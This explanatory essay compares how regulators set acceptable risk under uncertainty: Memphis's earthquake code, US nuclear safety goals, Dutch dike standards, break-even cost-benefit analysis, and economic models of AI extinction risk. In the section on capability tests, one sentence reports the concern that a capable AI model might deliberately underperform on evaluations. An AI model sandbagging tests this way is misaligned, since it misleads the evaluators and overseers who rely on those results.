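Stein, Tomasello and Newman also compared the new code's cost with earthquake losses. Builders in the Memphis area were spending about $2 billion a year on construction. They thought the new code could add 10% or more, over $200 million a year, compared with building to the local 1994 earthquake code. FEMA estimated that earthquake losses in the area averaged $17 million a year. The code therefore seemed to cost about twelve times as much each year as the losses it was meant to reduce. They added that the same money could pay for teachers, police officers or health insurance, which cost about $3,000 a year for each uninsured patient, so $200 million would insure about 67,000 people.

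The 10% was an initial estimate. In 2013 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, published a study in which engineers designed six types of building three ways: to resist wind only, to meet the local earthquake code, and to meet the newer national code. On average, the national code cost 1.65% more than the wind-only design and 0.53% more than the local code. The frame is only part of what a building costs, and it has to resist wind in any case.

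On $2 billion of construction, those percentages come to about $33 million and $11 million a year. The opponents' estimate of $200 million was nearly twenty times the second figure, which also measures the added cost over a local earthquake code. NIST priced a later edition of the code, with lower design values for Memphis, and its average of six building types may not match what the city builds, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

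Strengthening an existing building costs far more than making a new one stronger from the start. Stein and his co-authors estimate that it costs 25–33% as much as a new building. At the Veterans hospital in Memphis, a restoration that included earthquake strengthening cost $64 million, and the designers removed nine of the tower's fourteen floors. A city that thinks it may want stronger buildings later can save a great deal of money by requiring them when they are first built.

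### What the $17 million covers

Builders pay for the extra strength once, and it protects the building for as long as it stands, so comparing one year's spending with one year's losses is a mistake, even with the lower cost. On the other hand, the $17 million is the total loss for all buildings in the area, and a code for new construction doesn't reduce losses on old ones.

FEMA's figures make it possible to correct for both. A loss of $17 million a year at $388 per million dollars of buildings implies a total stock worth about $44 billion. One year's construction is worth $2 billion, so its share of the loss is:

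$2 billion × 0.000388 ≈ $780,000 a year

Over 50 years this adds up to about $39 million. The total is worth about $20 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year, which reflects that future savings are worth less than present ones. That is the most the code could save on one year's new buildings, counting only the losses FEMA included and assuming the code prevented all of them.

| Estimated cost for one year's construction | Millions of dollars | Share of the $20 million in losses the code must prevent to pay for itself |
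|---|---|---|
| Stein and co-authors, national code over local code | 200 | impossible (1,000%) |
| NIST, national code over wind-only design | 33 | impossible (165%) |
| NIST, national code over local code | 11 | 53% |

On these figures, moving from the local code to the national one would pay for itself if it prevented a little over half of the losses. That is a lot to expect from an extra half a percent of cost, especially as new buildings under the local code were probably already stronger than the average old building.

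But FEMA's figure covers only damage to buildings and their contents and some lost income. It leaves out deaths, injuries, and damage to roads, bridges and pipelines. In the National Institute of Building Sciences' national study of code benefits, avoided property damage made up less than half of the savings. An average yearly loss also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. Gary Patterson of the University of Memphis told Atkinson that after a large New Madrid earthquake, up to seven states and 18 metropolitan areas would be competing for help.

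NIST's study doesn't show how much of this the stronger designs would prevent, because it assessed the benefits largely by qualitative comparison. Its main contribution was an estimate of what the designs would cost.

This also assumes the USGS earthquake rate. If the chance of a large earthquake in 50 years is 0.4% instead of 10%, the expected losses from large earthquakes shrink by a factor of 25, and moving up to the national code becomes hard to justify economically. Smaller earthquakes would still cause some damage, and Patterson put the 50-year chance of one of magnitude 6 or more at 25–40%.

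The cost study still changed the argument a great deal. If the code had really cost $200 million a year, it would have been a poor investment in building protection even at the earthquake rate USGS assumed, and the seismologists' dispute would hardly have mattered. At $11 million a year, the code is worth the money if USGS is about right, and only a modest waste if Stein is. Engineers could estimate the cost from drawings and price lists, while seismologists may have to wait centuries for enough earthquakes to settle the rate. A regulator who can't measure the probability of harm can still measure a rule's cost and use break-even analysis to work out how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to be worth it.

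### What Memphis decided

The opponents prevailed for several years. Frankel (2008) wrote in *The balance*, a message to a mailing list on earthquake hazards, that Memphis was letting engineers design ordinary ten-storey buildings for forces 45% lower than its code had required until 2005. Frankel objected that this was well below the shaking to expect in a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes. It was even below what people in Memphis had reported in 1843, when an earthquake of about magnitude 6 struck Marked Tree, Arkansas. Frankel suggested asking residents what they thought of the change.

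Tennessee law eventually required Memphis to update its code. Cities and counties could enforce their own codes only if they adopted the International Building Code, in an edition no more than seven years old. State auditors visited in February 2009 and found Memphis and Shelby County, which share a code office, still using earthquake rules from the 1999 edition of an older model code, with a local ordinance added. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Exempt Jurisdiction Audit Report* (2010) records that they had not fixed this a year later. The department would, however, accept a local amendment that let engineers use the 2010 edition of ASCE 7 for earthquake forces. That edition contained the new maps based on a 1% chance of collapse, which had lower values for Memphis.

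Shelby County then adopted the 2012 International Building Code without the waivers it had allowed before. NIST dates the decision to October 2013, and Atkinson to October 2012. Patterson said this made the county's code stricter than the state's for the first time. Developers of commercial buildings had little reason to fight it. *New code rules rattle Memphis, Shelby home builders* (Charlier, 2012) reported that these developers had been working to strict earthquake standards for several years, and that the forces they had to design for had just gone down.

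Houses caused more trouble, mainly because the new residential code required extra panels to brace the walls. The head of the local code office told Charlier that it could add as much as 20–25% to the cost of a home. County commissioners later said 15–50%, according to another television report, reposted in *Plan to Loosen Seismic Codes Could Save Homebuyers Money* (Handler, 2013). In 2015 Tomasello said 10–15%. Reggie Garner, who was already building to the code in Collierville, a suburb that had adopted it early, gave Charlier a much lower figure of $4,000 to $6,000 on a 4,000-square-foot house, or about 1–1.5%. Garner was only one builder, and the percentage would be higher on a smaller house, but the figure came from houses Garner had built.

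By May 2013 the city council and county commission were considering looser rules for houses. A 2013 state bill would have let local amendments be less strict than the state's codes, but it died in a subcommittee. In August 2015 a local ordinance to treat houses as if they were in an area of moderate rather than high earthquake hazard passed its second reading. Pro Builder's *Memphis may relax seismic codes* (2015) reported later that month that it still needed a third.

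Memphis now uses the 2021 International Building Code with local amendments, according to Pulley, a company that tracks building permits. The Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office's *Currently Adopted Codes* lists the same edition for the state. Houses still come under a separate residential code, also with local amendments. In 2021 the city and county extended that code to small blocks of three to six homes, according to *Memphis and Shelby County, TN, International Residential Code With Local Amendments* (2021).

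## How do regulators decide how much risk is acceptable?

Engineers can always make a building a little stronger, so regulators writing a strict rule must decide when to stop requiring more protection. They call the risk that remains at that point acceptable risk. The American earthquake code sets this at a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, largely because buildings in the western United States already met that figure on average. Nuclear regulators and Dutch flood engineers gave more explicit reasons for their numbers.

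In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop a safety requirement that lacks a clear stopping point. For about 50 years it has limited radiation doses, currently to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. It has also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. The proposal would end that requirement but keep the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the requirement to telling drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, which could mean 50 or 25. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, who warned that companies would lose an incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public.

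*NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the proposal keeps the assumption that even a small dose adds some risk of cancer, but narrows where it applies. If that assumption is right, a cheap measure that lowers doses is worth taking even when they are already below the limit. A regulator can also make "reasonably" precise by setting a price for each unit of dose avoided. In the early 1980s, a figure of $1,000 per person-rem was already in use in radiation protection, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten. Under such a rule, a company can stop when the next improvement would cost more than the set price for each person-rem it avoids.

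### A thousandth of everyday risk

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down, and a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted the first numerical safety targets in 1980, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, roughly a large reactor's yearly output. For the same output from nuclear power, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

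The NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986. Its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, sets out two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. In lecture notes, Kadak (2008) put the first limit at 5 in 10 million a year and the second at 2 in a million a year.

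The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It also said a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The figure is therefore a judgment, but people can compare it with risks they already live with.

Engineers can't easily check such small death rates, so they use a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of severe core damage, an earlier stage of an accident. An industry group had proposed the same number in 1981, so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once every several decades across all the reactors it expected. With 100 reactors, the benchmark allows an average of one case of severe core damage a century. If the containment building then fails in no more than one case in ten, a large release of radioactive material happens at most once in 100,000 reactor-years.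 NRC (1997) describes a staff proposal to apply that figure to releases early in an accident when judging changes to existing plants.

The NRC decided in 1990 that its probability estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Plants must instead follow detailed rules on design, testing and operation, and the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. The 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk. Staff spent years trying to define a "large release" for a separate guideline that would limit the chance of one to 1 in a million a year. They gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals.

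### The height of a Dutch dike

In February 1953 a storm flooded the southwestern Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high a dike should be to minimize the total cost of dikes and floods.

Let P be the yearly probability that water rises above a dike of height h. Records of past storms suggest that P falls exponentially as the dike gets higher:

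P = e^(−(h − A)/B)

A and B are constants fitted to the records. If raising the dike costs I per metre and a flood causes damage D, the cost to minimize is:

I × (h − h₀) + P × D / r

Here h₀ is the present height and r is the discount rate after allowing for growth. Dividing the expected yearly loss by r gives the present value of all future losses. The best height is where the last centimetre costs as much as it saves, which gives:

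P = I × B × r / D

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* lists the values for South Holland used by the first Delta Committee, which advised the government after the flood. Raising the dikes cost 40.1 million guilders per metre, B was 0.33 metres, r was 1.5% and a flood would cause 24.2 billion guilders of damage. The formula gives a flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year and a dike 5.83 metres high.

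The standard that followed was less demanding, requiring dikes to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, or about 5.0 metres on the same curve. A well-built dike has some margin above its design level, so the real chance of a flood could be lower than 1 in 10,000. Even so, the official number was a political choice informed by the calculation.

The formula also shows why a fixed flood probability goes out of date. If cities grow and the damage D doubles, the best flood probability halves, so the expected yearly loss, P × D, stays at I × B × r, or about 200,000 guilders in this example. Van Dantzig's solution returned the dike to the same flood probability after each investment. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) corrected this, because in a growing economy it can be better to keep the expected loss within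 a constant range.

The Netherlands changed its flood standards in 2017. Under its Delta Programme, the government promises that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike will have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. If a flood would kill one in every 100 people in an area, for example, the yearly chance of that flood must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Officials also calculated the economically best level of protection and considered the chance of many deaths at once. The textbook chapter *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* reports that the strictest of the three results set the standard for each stretch of dike. A purely economic rule would have given people in poor or thinly populated areas less protection, because a flood there destroys less property.

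### A range instead of a single number

British regulators use two boundaries. In nuclear safety, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the two figures in a comparison with AI.

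*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, explains how this works at a nuclear site. The operator submits a safety case, a document that lists the hazards and argues that the cost of reducing the risk further would be out of proportion to the benefit. A regulator can therefore insist on a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, whereas under van Dantzig's formula, spending stops once the two are equal. The kind of argument Nieh complains about is still possible, but only between the scheme's two boundaries.

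### The numbers on one scale

| Standard | Event | Chances in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| US building code, outside the capped areas | A building collapses in an earthquake | 200 |
| US nuclear benchmark | A reactor's core suffers severe damage | 100 |
| US nuclear benchmark | A reactor has a large early release | 10 |
| US nuclear health goal | A person within ten miles dies of cancer caused by the plant | 2 |
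| US nuclear health goal | A person within a mile dies promptly in a reactor accident | 0.5 |
| First Delta Committee | Water exceeds the design level in South Holland | 100 |
| Dutch standard since 2017 | A person behind a dike dies in a flood | 10 |
| UK nuclear, upper boundary | Risk of death becomes unacceptable | 100 |
| UK nuclear, lower boundary | Risk of death becomes broadly acceptable | 1 |

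The building code can be as strict as the Dutch limit, even though its figure is twenty times as high, because a collapse does not kill everyone who uses the building. If a collapse kills one in ten of the people inside and a resident is at home half the time, the resident's risk of death is 200 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10 in a million a year, the same as the Dutch limit.

Core damage is less likely to kill people, because the containment may hold and people nearby may escape. A plant with a large early release once in 100,000 years would meet the prompt-death goal if each release killed no more than 5% of the people within a mile. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reports that recent accident studies found significant margins between the benchmarks and the health goals.

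The standards also differ in what they cover and how binding they are. The building figure covers only earthquakes, while the nuclear health goals cover many kinds of reactor accidents. The Dutch figure is a minimum level of protection set in national policy, while the core-damage figure is a benchmark that a plant may legally miss. The unit of time can also mislead. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent a safe landing should be rarer than one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit equals 3 in a million a year for an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year.

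### Accidents that kill many people at once

Some regulators require more protection against one accident that kills 1,000 people than against 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The NRC's advisory committee proposed this in 1980, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Analysts usually apply such a coefficient as an exponent, so an accident with N deaths counts as N^1.2 deaths, and 1,000 deaths at once would count as about 4,000.

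Engineers often show these limits on an FN-curve, a graph of how frequently accidents kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes it as the usual way to show risk to society. A neutral limit allows accidents ten times as deadly to happen a tenth as often. A regulator who wants extra protection against large accidents might allow those ten times as deadly to happen only a hundredth as often.

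Regulators have good reasons to give large accidents extra weight. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that might have recovered from the same number of deaths spread over decades. The NRC worried in 1986 that a severe accident would also erode public confidence in nuclear power, even if it hurt nobody. Engineers have also seen few very large accidents, so they are more likely to have underestimated them.

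But each victim loses as much whether or not others die too, and giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent either ten separate deaths a year or an accident that kills 1,000 people once every 200 years. The accident kills an average of five people a year, but if the regulator raises the death toll of each accident to the power of 1.2, it counts as about 20. The regulator therefore prevents the accident, and on average five more people die each year than if it had prevented the separate deaths.

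A regulator can avoid some of this by counting the wider damage directly, such as lost homes or years of disruption, instead of inflating the number of deaths. That works less well for a disaster so large that nobody would be left to rebuild, because the losses then include everything that survivors would have gone on to do. The NRC's final health goals give no extra weight to large accidents and are the same for a plant near a city as for a remote one. The Dutch kept a separate test for accidents that kill many people.

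### Who sets the level for AI?

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they meet the standard. Developers of frontier AI mostly choose their own stopping points. They base these on capability thresholds, and few express them as a probability of harm. For instance, a developer might require stronger safeguards before releasing a model that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

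Some researchers want to base these thresholds on numerical levels of risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and co-authors that breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimates how likely each would be without AI. It then uses a model's test results to estimate how much AI changes those probabilities, and combines them into an estimate of overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

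A simplified example shows how a risk threshold could become a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful attack with a certain weapon, and that five groups try each year. Each attempt must then have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. A developer would have to judge which test results imply that a model raises an attempt's chance of success above that level. Both the number of groups and the link between a laboratory test and a real attack are hard to estimate, and an error in either would change the capability threshold.

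The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers to define criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. The margin should allow for a model that improves after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that users get around. But the code does not set a maximum acceptable risk. Developers may express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and the code's example of a numerical estimate has X and Y in place of percentages.

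American nuclear regulation has moved slightly in the same direction. In March 2026, the NRC approved an optional licensing route in which companies building new reactors propose their own risk measures and objectives (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). They still need an NRC licence to operate.

Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers often leave out the safety margin. They also object that capability thresholds show mainly that a harm is possible. A model's abilities don't indicate how many people want to misuse it or how well their targets are defended, so it is hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. Capability tests may also miss some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights.

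Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every step looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its original level. Developers tend to assess each danger separately, without deciding how much total risk they would accept. The NRC's advisers dealt with a similar problem in 1985 by supporting a principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any safety goal.

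### Numbers nobody can check

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions, or included a plan to estimate it. The frameworks mostly listed foreseeable dangers and ways to handle them, whereas mature industries assume they have missed some dangers and allow for them.

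Collman and colleagues believe that anyone who built superintelligence now would most likely cause a disaster, and many developers disagree. Their complaint about the missing number doesn't depend on that belief, because a developer who thinks the risk is tiny could still publish an estimate for others to criticize. Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, but Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds.

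Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the thresholds are at least testable, since an outside evaluator can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe, and a company that had to publish an estimate of that chance might pick assumptions that made it acceptable.

The NRC's history partly supports this reply. Even with data on how often pumps and valves fail, the NRC did not trust its risk estimates enough to license plants by them. It relied on rules that inspectors could check plants against, and used its risk goals to judge those rules. AI regulators could do the same, using a stated level of acceptable risk to help set capability thresholds. Most developers have such thresholds but have not based them on a stated level of acceptable risk.

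The tests are also better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but one that fails may do better with more skilled prompting or further training. Collman and colleagues add that a capable model might deliberately underperform. A developer therefore needs to act well before test results reach the dangerous level. It can estimate how early by comparing what testers found before past releases with what users later got the same models to do.

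## Can cost-benefit analysis justify a strict rule without a known probability?

When experts dispute how likely a disaster is, as they did in Memphis, a regulator can calculate the break-even probability, at which a rule's expected benefit equals its cost.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the yearly probability of the disaster without the rule, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the rule removes, and C the rule's yearly cost. Without the rule, the expected loss is pL a year. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − r)pL, so the rule saves rpL a year on average. The rule is worth its cost if rpL is greater than C, which means that p must be greater than:

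p* = C / (rL)

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The break-even probability is 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2% a year, which is one disaster every 500 years on average.

The rule breaks even if the disaster has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about once in 500 years. If experts' estimates run from 0.5% to 5% a year, the rule is worth its cost on every estimate, and the regulator doesn't have to decide who is right. If all the estimates are below 0.1%, the regulator can reject the rule just as confidently. If they run from 0.01% to 1%, the disagreement still matters, but the experts only have to settle whether the probability is above or below 0.2%.

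The regulator also has to decide whose estimates are credible. If a single extreme estimate were enough to reopen the question, anyone who disliked a rule could block it by finding an expert to supply one.

The other figures in the formula may be uncertain too. Engineers can simulate how much a stronger frame lowers the chance of collapse, but for a rule about a new technology, r may be as disputed as p. If the rule in the example removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 5% a year. A regulator who can estimate neither p nor r can at least consider their product, which is the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly chance of disaster. The rule pays for itself if that reduction is at least C/L, or 0.1 percentage points in the example.

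The cost C should include whatever people lose because of the rule, such as the benefits of a medicine that reaches them later. For a rule that delays a useful technology, these losses can be far larger than the cost of tests and paperwork. If these losses brought C to $10 billion a year, the break-even probability in the original example would be 2%.

### What American agencies do without a number

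The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse major rules in Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, and agencies began applying the new version to proposed rules in March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), directing OMB to reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

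The 2003 circular requires a formal analysis of probabilities for rules with economic effects of $1 billion a year or more. Where an agency can't quantify an important benefit, it should do a break-even analysis. Where the science is too uncertain to assign probabilities, the agency may present several scenarios without saying how likely each is.

The two versions also treat distant disasters differently. The 2003 version has agencies discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The 2023 version used a rate that started at 2.0% and fell gradually to 1.1% for effects more than a century away, as the National Law Review reported. Avoiding a $1 trillion loss 50 years from now is worth about $372 billion today at 2%, $228 billion at 3% and $34 billion at 7%. The break-even probability for such a loss is therefore about eleven times as high at 7% as at 2%.

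Agencies often leave important benefits out of their totals. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, surveyed 106 major rules issued from 2010 to 2013. Only two had fully quantified costs and benefits, according to Graham and Noe (2026), two former White House regulatory officials who think agencies do too little cost-benefit analysis. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that in fiscal year 2023, OMB reviewed 30 major rules that did more than transfer federal money, and 11 of them did not quantify either costs or benefits.

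Masur and Posner object that an agency which omits some of the benefits can't know whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. It may approve a rule by citing unquantified benefits that are in fact too small, or reject a good rule because the benefits it could count fell short. Break-even analysis shows how large the benefits must be to justify the cost. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and the agency values each life saved at $10 million, the rule has to save 100 lives a year, or do something else of equal value. The agency must then explain why it expects that much, which is still a guess, but one that others can dispute.

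In January 2026, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped giving a dollar value to some health benefits of cleaner air in a rule on gas turbine emissions, arguing that the figures had conveyed too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency will still estimate the emissions avoided, and that under the Clean Air Act it sets standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. But the EPA could have shown its uncertainty with a range of dollar values, since readers can easily treat the benefits as zero when only the costs are in dollars.

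*Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distinguishes the common case, in which an agency can give only a wide range, from the rarer case of Knightian uncertainty, in which it cannot give even that. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, has proposed that agencies facing the rarer case should say so openly, explain why the outcome matters to the decision and summarize the evidence. The Department of Transportation went further in April 2026 by letting its officials skip cost-benefit analysis if they explain why the need for safety makes it unwarranted, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

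Trump's 2025 order also added a requirement that applies regardless of a rule's benefits. For each new regulation, an agency must name at least ten existing ones to repeal and offset the new costs by cutting existing regulatory costs. A rule that saved $12 for every $1 it cost would still have to meet this requirement unless an exception applied, such as the one for national security.

### When the expected loss has no limit

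The break-even formula also needs a figure for the loss. Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected loss from some catastrophes may have no upper limit. This result became known as the dismal theorem.

The argument begins with the difficulty of learning about extremes from few observations. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average. If analysts also know the standard deviation, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they must instead estimate the standard deviation from only four observations, the true one may be much larger than their estimate. Under standard assumptions, the chance of a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the average is then about 1 in 270.

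Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. With four observations, the chance of a value more than z standard deviations from the mean falls roughly in proportion to 1/z⁴. With 20 observations it falls as 1/z²⁰, much faster but still more slowly than under a bell curve.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. In a common version, each halving of people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, so after z halvings it is worth 4^z times as much.

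Suppose that climate change could halve consumption any number of times, that each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, and that the chance of more than z halvings falls as 1/z⁴. Outcomes worse than z halvings then add at least a constant times 4^z/z⁴ to the expected value of an extra dollar. That ratio is about 105 at ten halvings and about 6.9 million at twenty, and it grows without limit, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. The expected loss of welfare is infinite for the same reason. With a bell curve, the probabilities fall fast enough to keep both finite.

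If L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, so a rule against the catastrophe would pass whatever it cost. Weitzman, who did not recommend unlimited spending, meant the theorem as a warning that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on what the analyst assumes about extremes nobody has observed.

Nordhaus (2010), whose model of climate economics is among the most widely used, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get closer to having nothing. In 2011, Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, wrote that he thought the second condition made little sense. He showed that if the value of an extra dollar has a maximum, its expected value is finite however fat the tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the maximum and how much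 damage warming does.

Pindyck's objection seems right. Ten halvings would leave people with less than a thousandth of what they consume now, and nobody could live on that. The theorem's infinite result comes from worlds where nobody survives to value the extra dollar. An infinite loss also wouldn't help a regulator choose between rules, since a rule that removed 1% of it and a rule that removed 99% would both have infinite benefits.

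But setting a maximum doesn't remove the difficulty that worried Weitzman. Under the same assumption about the value of money, each further halving allowed before the maximum applies makes that maximum four times as high, and climate data can't show where to set it. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the theorem's way of expressing them. A regulator should therefore try several limits on the loss and see whether the decision changes.

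### The value of waiting

It can be better to wait even when the expected gain from going ahead is positive. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has an extra drawback, because it removes the chance to act on what people learn later. If a government leaves a wild valley alone now, it can still flood it next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

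Suppose a company wants to release a product that has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing $100 billion in benefits, and a 20% chance of doing $300 billion of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or $20 billion on average. Now suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefits by $10 billion but reveal whether the product is safe. The company would release only a safe product, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or $72 billion on average. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open option value.

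If the company learned nothing during the year and released the product anyway, waiting would be worth only $12 billion, less than releasing at once. Waiting is better if the company has more than about a 13% chance of finding out during the year whether the product is dangerous. The case for delay therefore depends on how much people are likely to learn and on the harm being permanent. If the company could recall a dangerous product before it did much damage, it would do better to release the product and watch what happened.

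The same reasoning can count against a strict rule. Builders can't recover the money they put into a stronger frame if the hazard turns out to be small, and patients who die waiting for a delayed medicine don't benefit when it is approved. The 2003 circular tells agencies to consider doing more research before issuing a rule whose net benefits are very uncertain, especially if it would require large, irreversible investments. In Memphis, either choice risked an irreversible loss, because strengthening a finished building costs many times more than building it strong. A regulator has to compare the two losses and consider which choice would let people learn more.

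In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by waiting and by using it. Wider use may reveal dangers that no laboratory would find, but in the model nobody can scale it back afterwards. They assume that the company in charge may know more than the regulator, and that it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad.

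The best rule in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as news arrives. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster. A company with private doubts may go slower. They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. But the regulator can't calculate the limit without a starting probability that the technology is dangerous, and the model assumes that everyone agrees on one.

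### What economists have calculated for AI

Economists have recently applied these tools to the risk that AI kills everyone. They avoid infinite losses by valuing each life at around $10 million, as American agencies do. Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by calculating that, at this value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States.

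How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In the main case of Jones's model, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction about ten years from now, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones also assumes that people value only their own lives, not those of future generations. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output each year for the decade. Jones then changed one assumption at a time.

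| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of output a year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

The model also has a break-even probability, below which even the first dollar of spending is not worthwhile. By Jones's approximation, this is an extinction risk of about a third of 1% over the decade. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the break-even risk would be about 1.7%, and the best response to a 1% risk would be to spend nothing.

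Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for most of the other figures. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so 65.1% is not the probability that society should spend at least 1%. The simulations show that a small risk can justify a large cost without any appeal to future generations, provided that the spending works, though nobody has good evidence on whether it would.

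Growiec and Prettner came to a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), finding that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth paying for even if the risk is low, and that society invests far too little in it. But in an earlier model, Jones (2024) found that a fairly large one-time risk of extinction can be worth taking in exchange for much faster growth if AI would also help people live longer, in which case a strict rule that delayed AI would also shorten lives.

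In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary US cost-benefit rules to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

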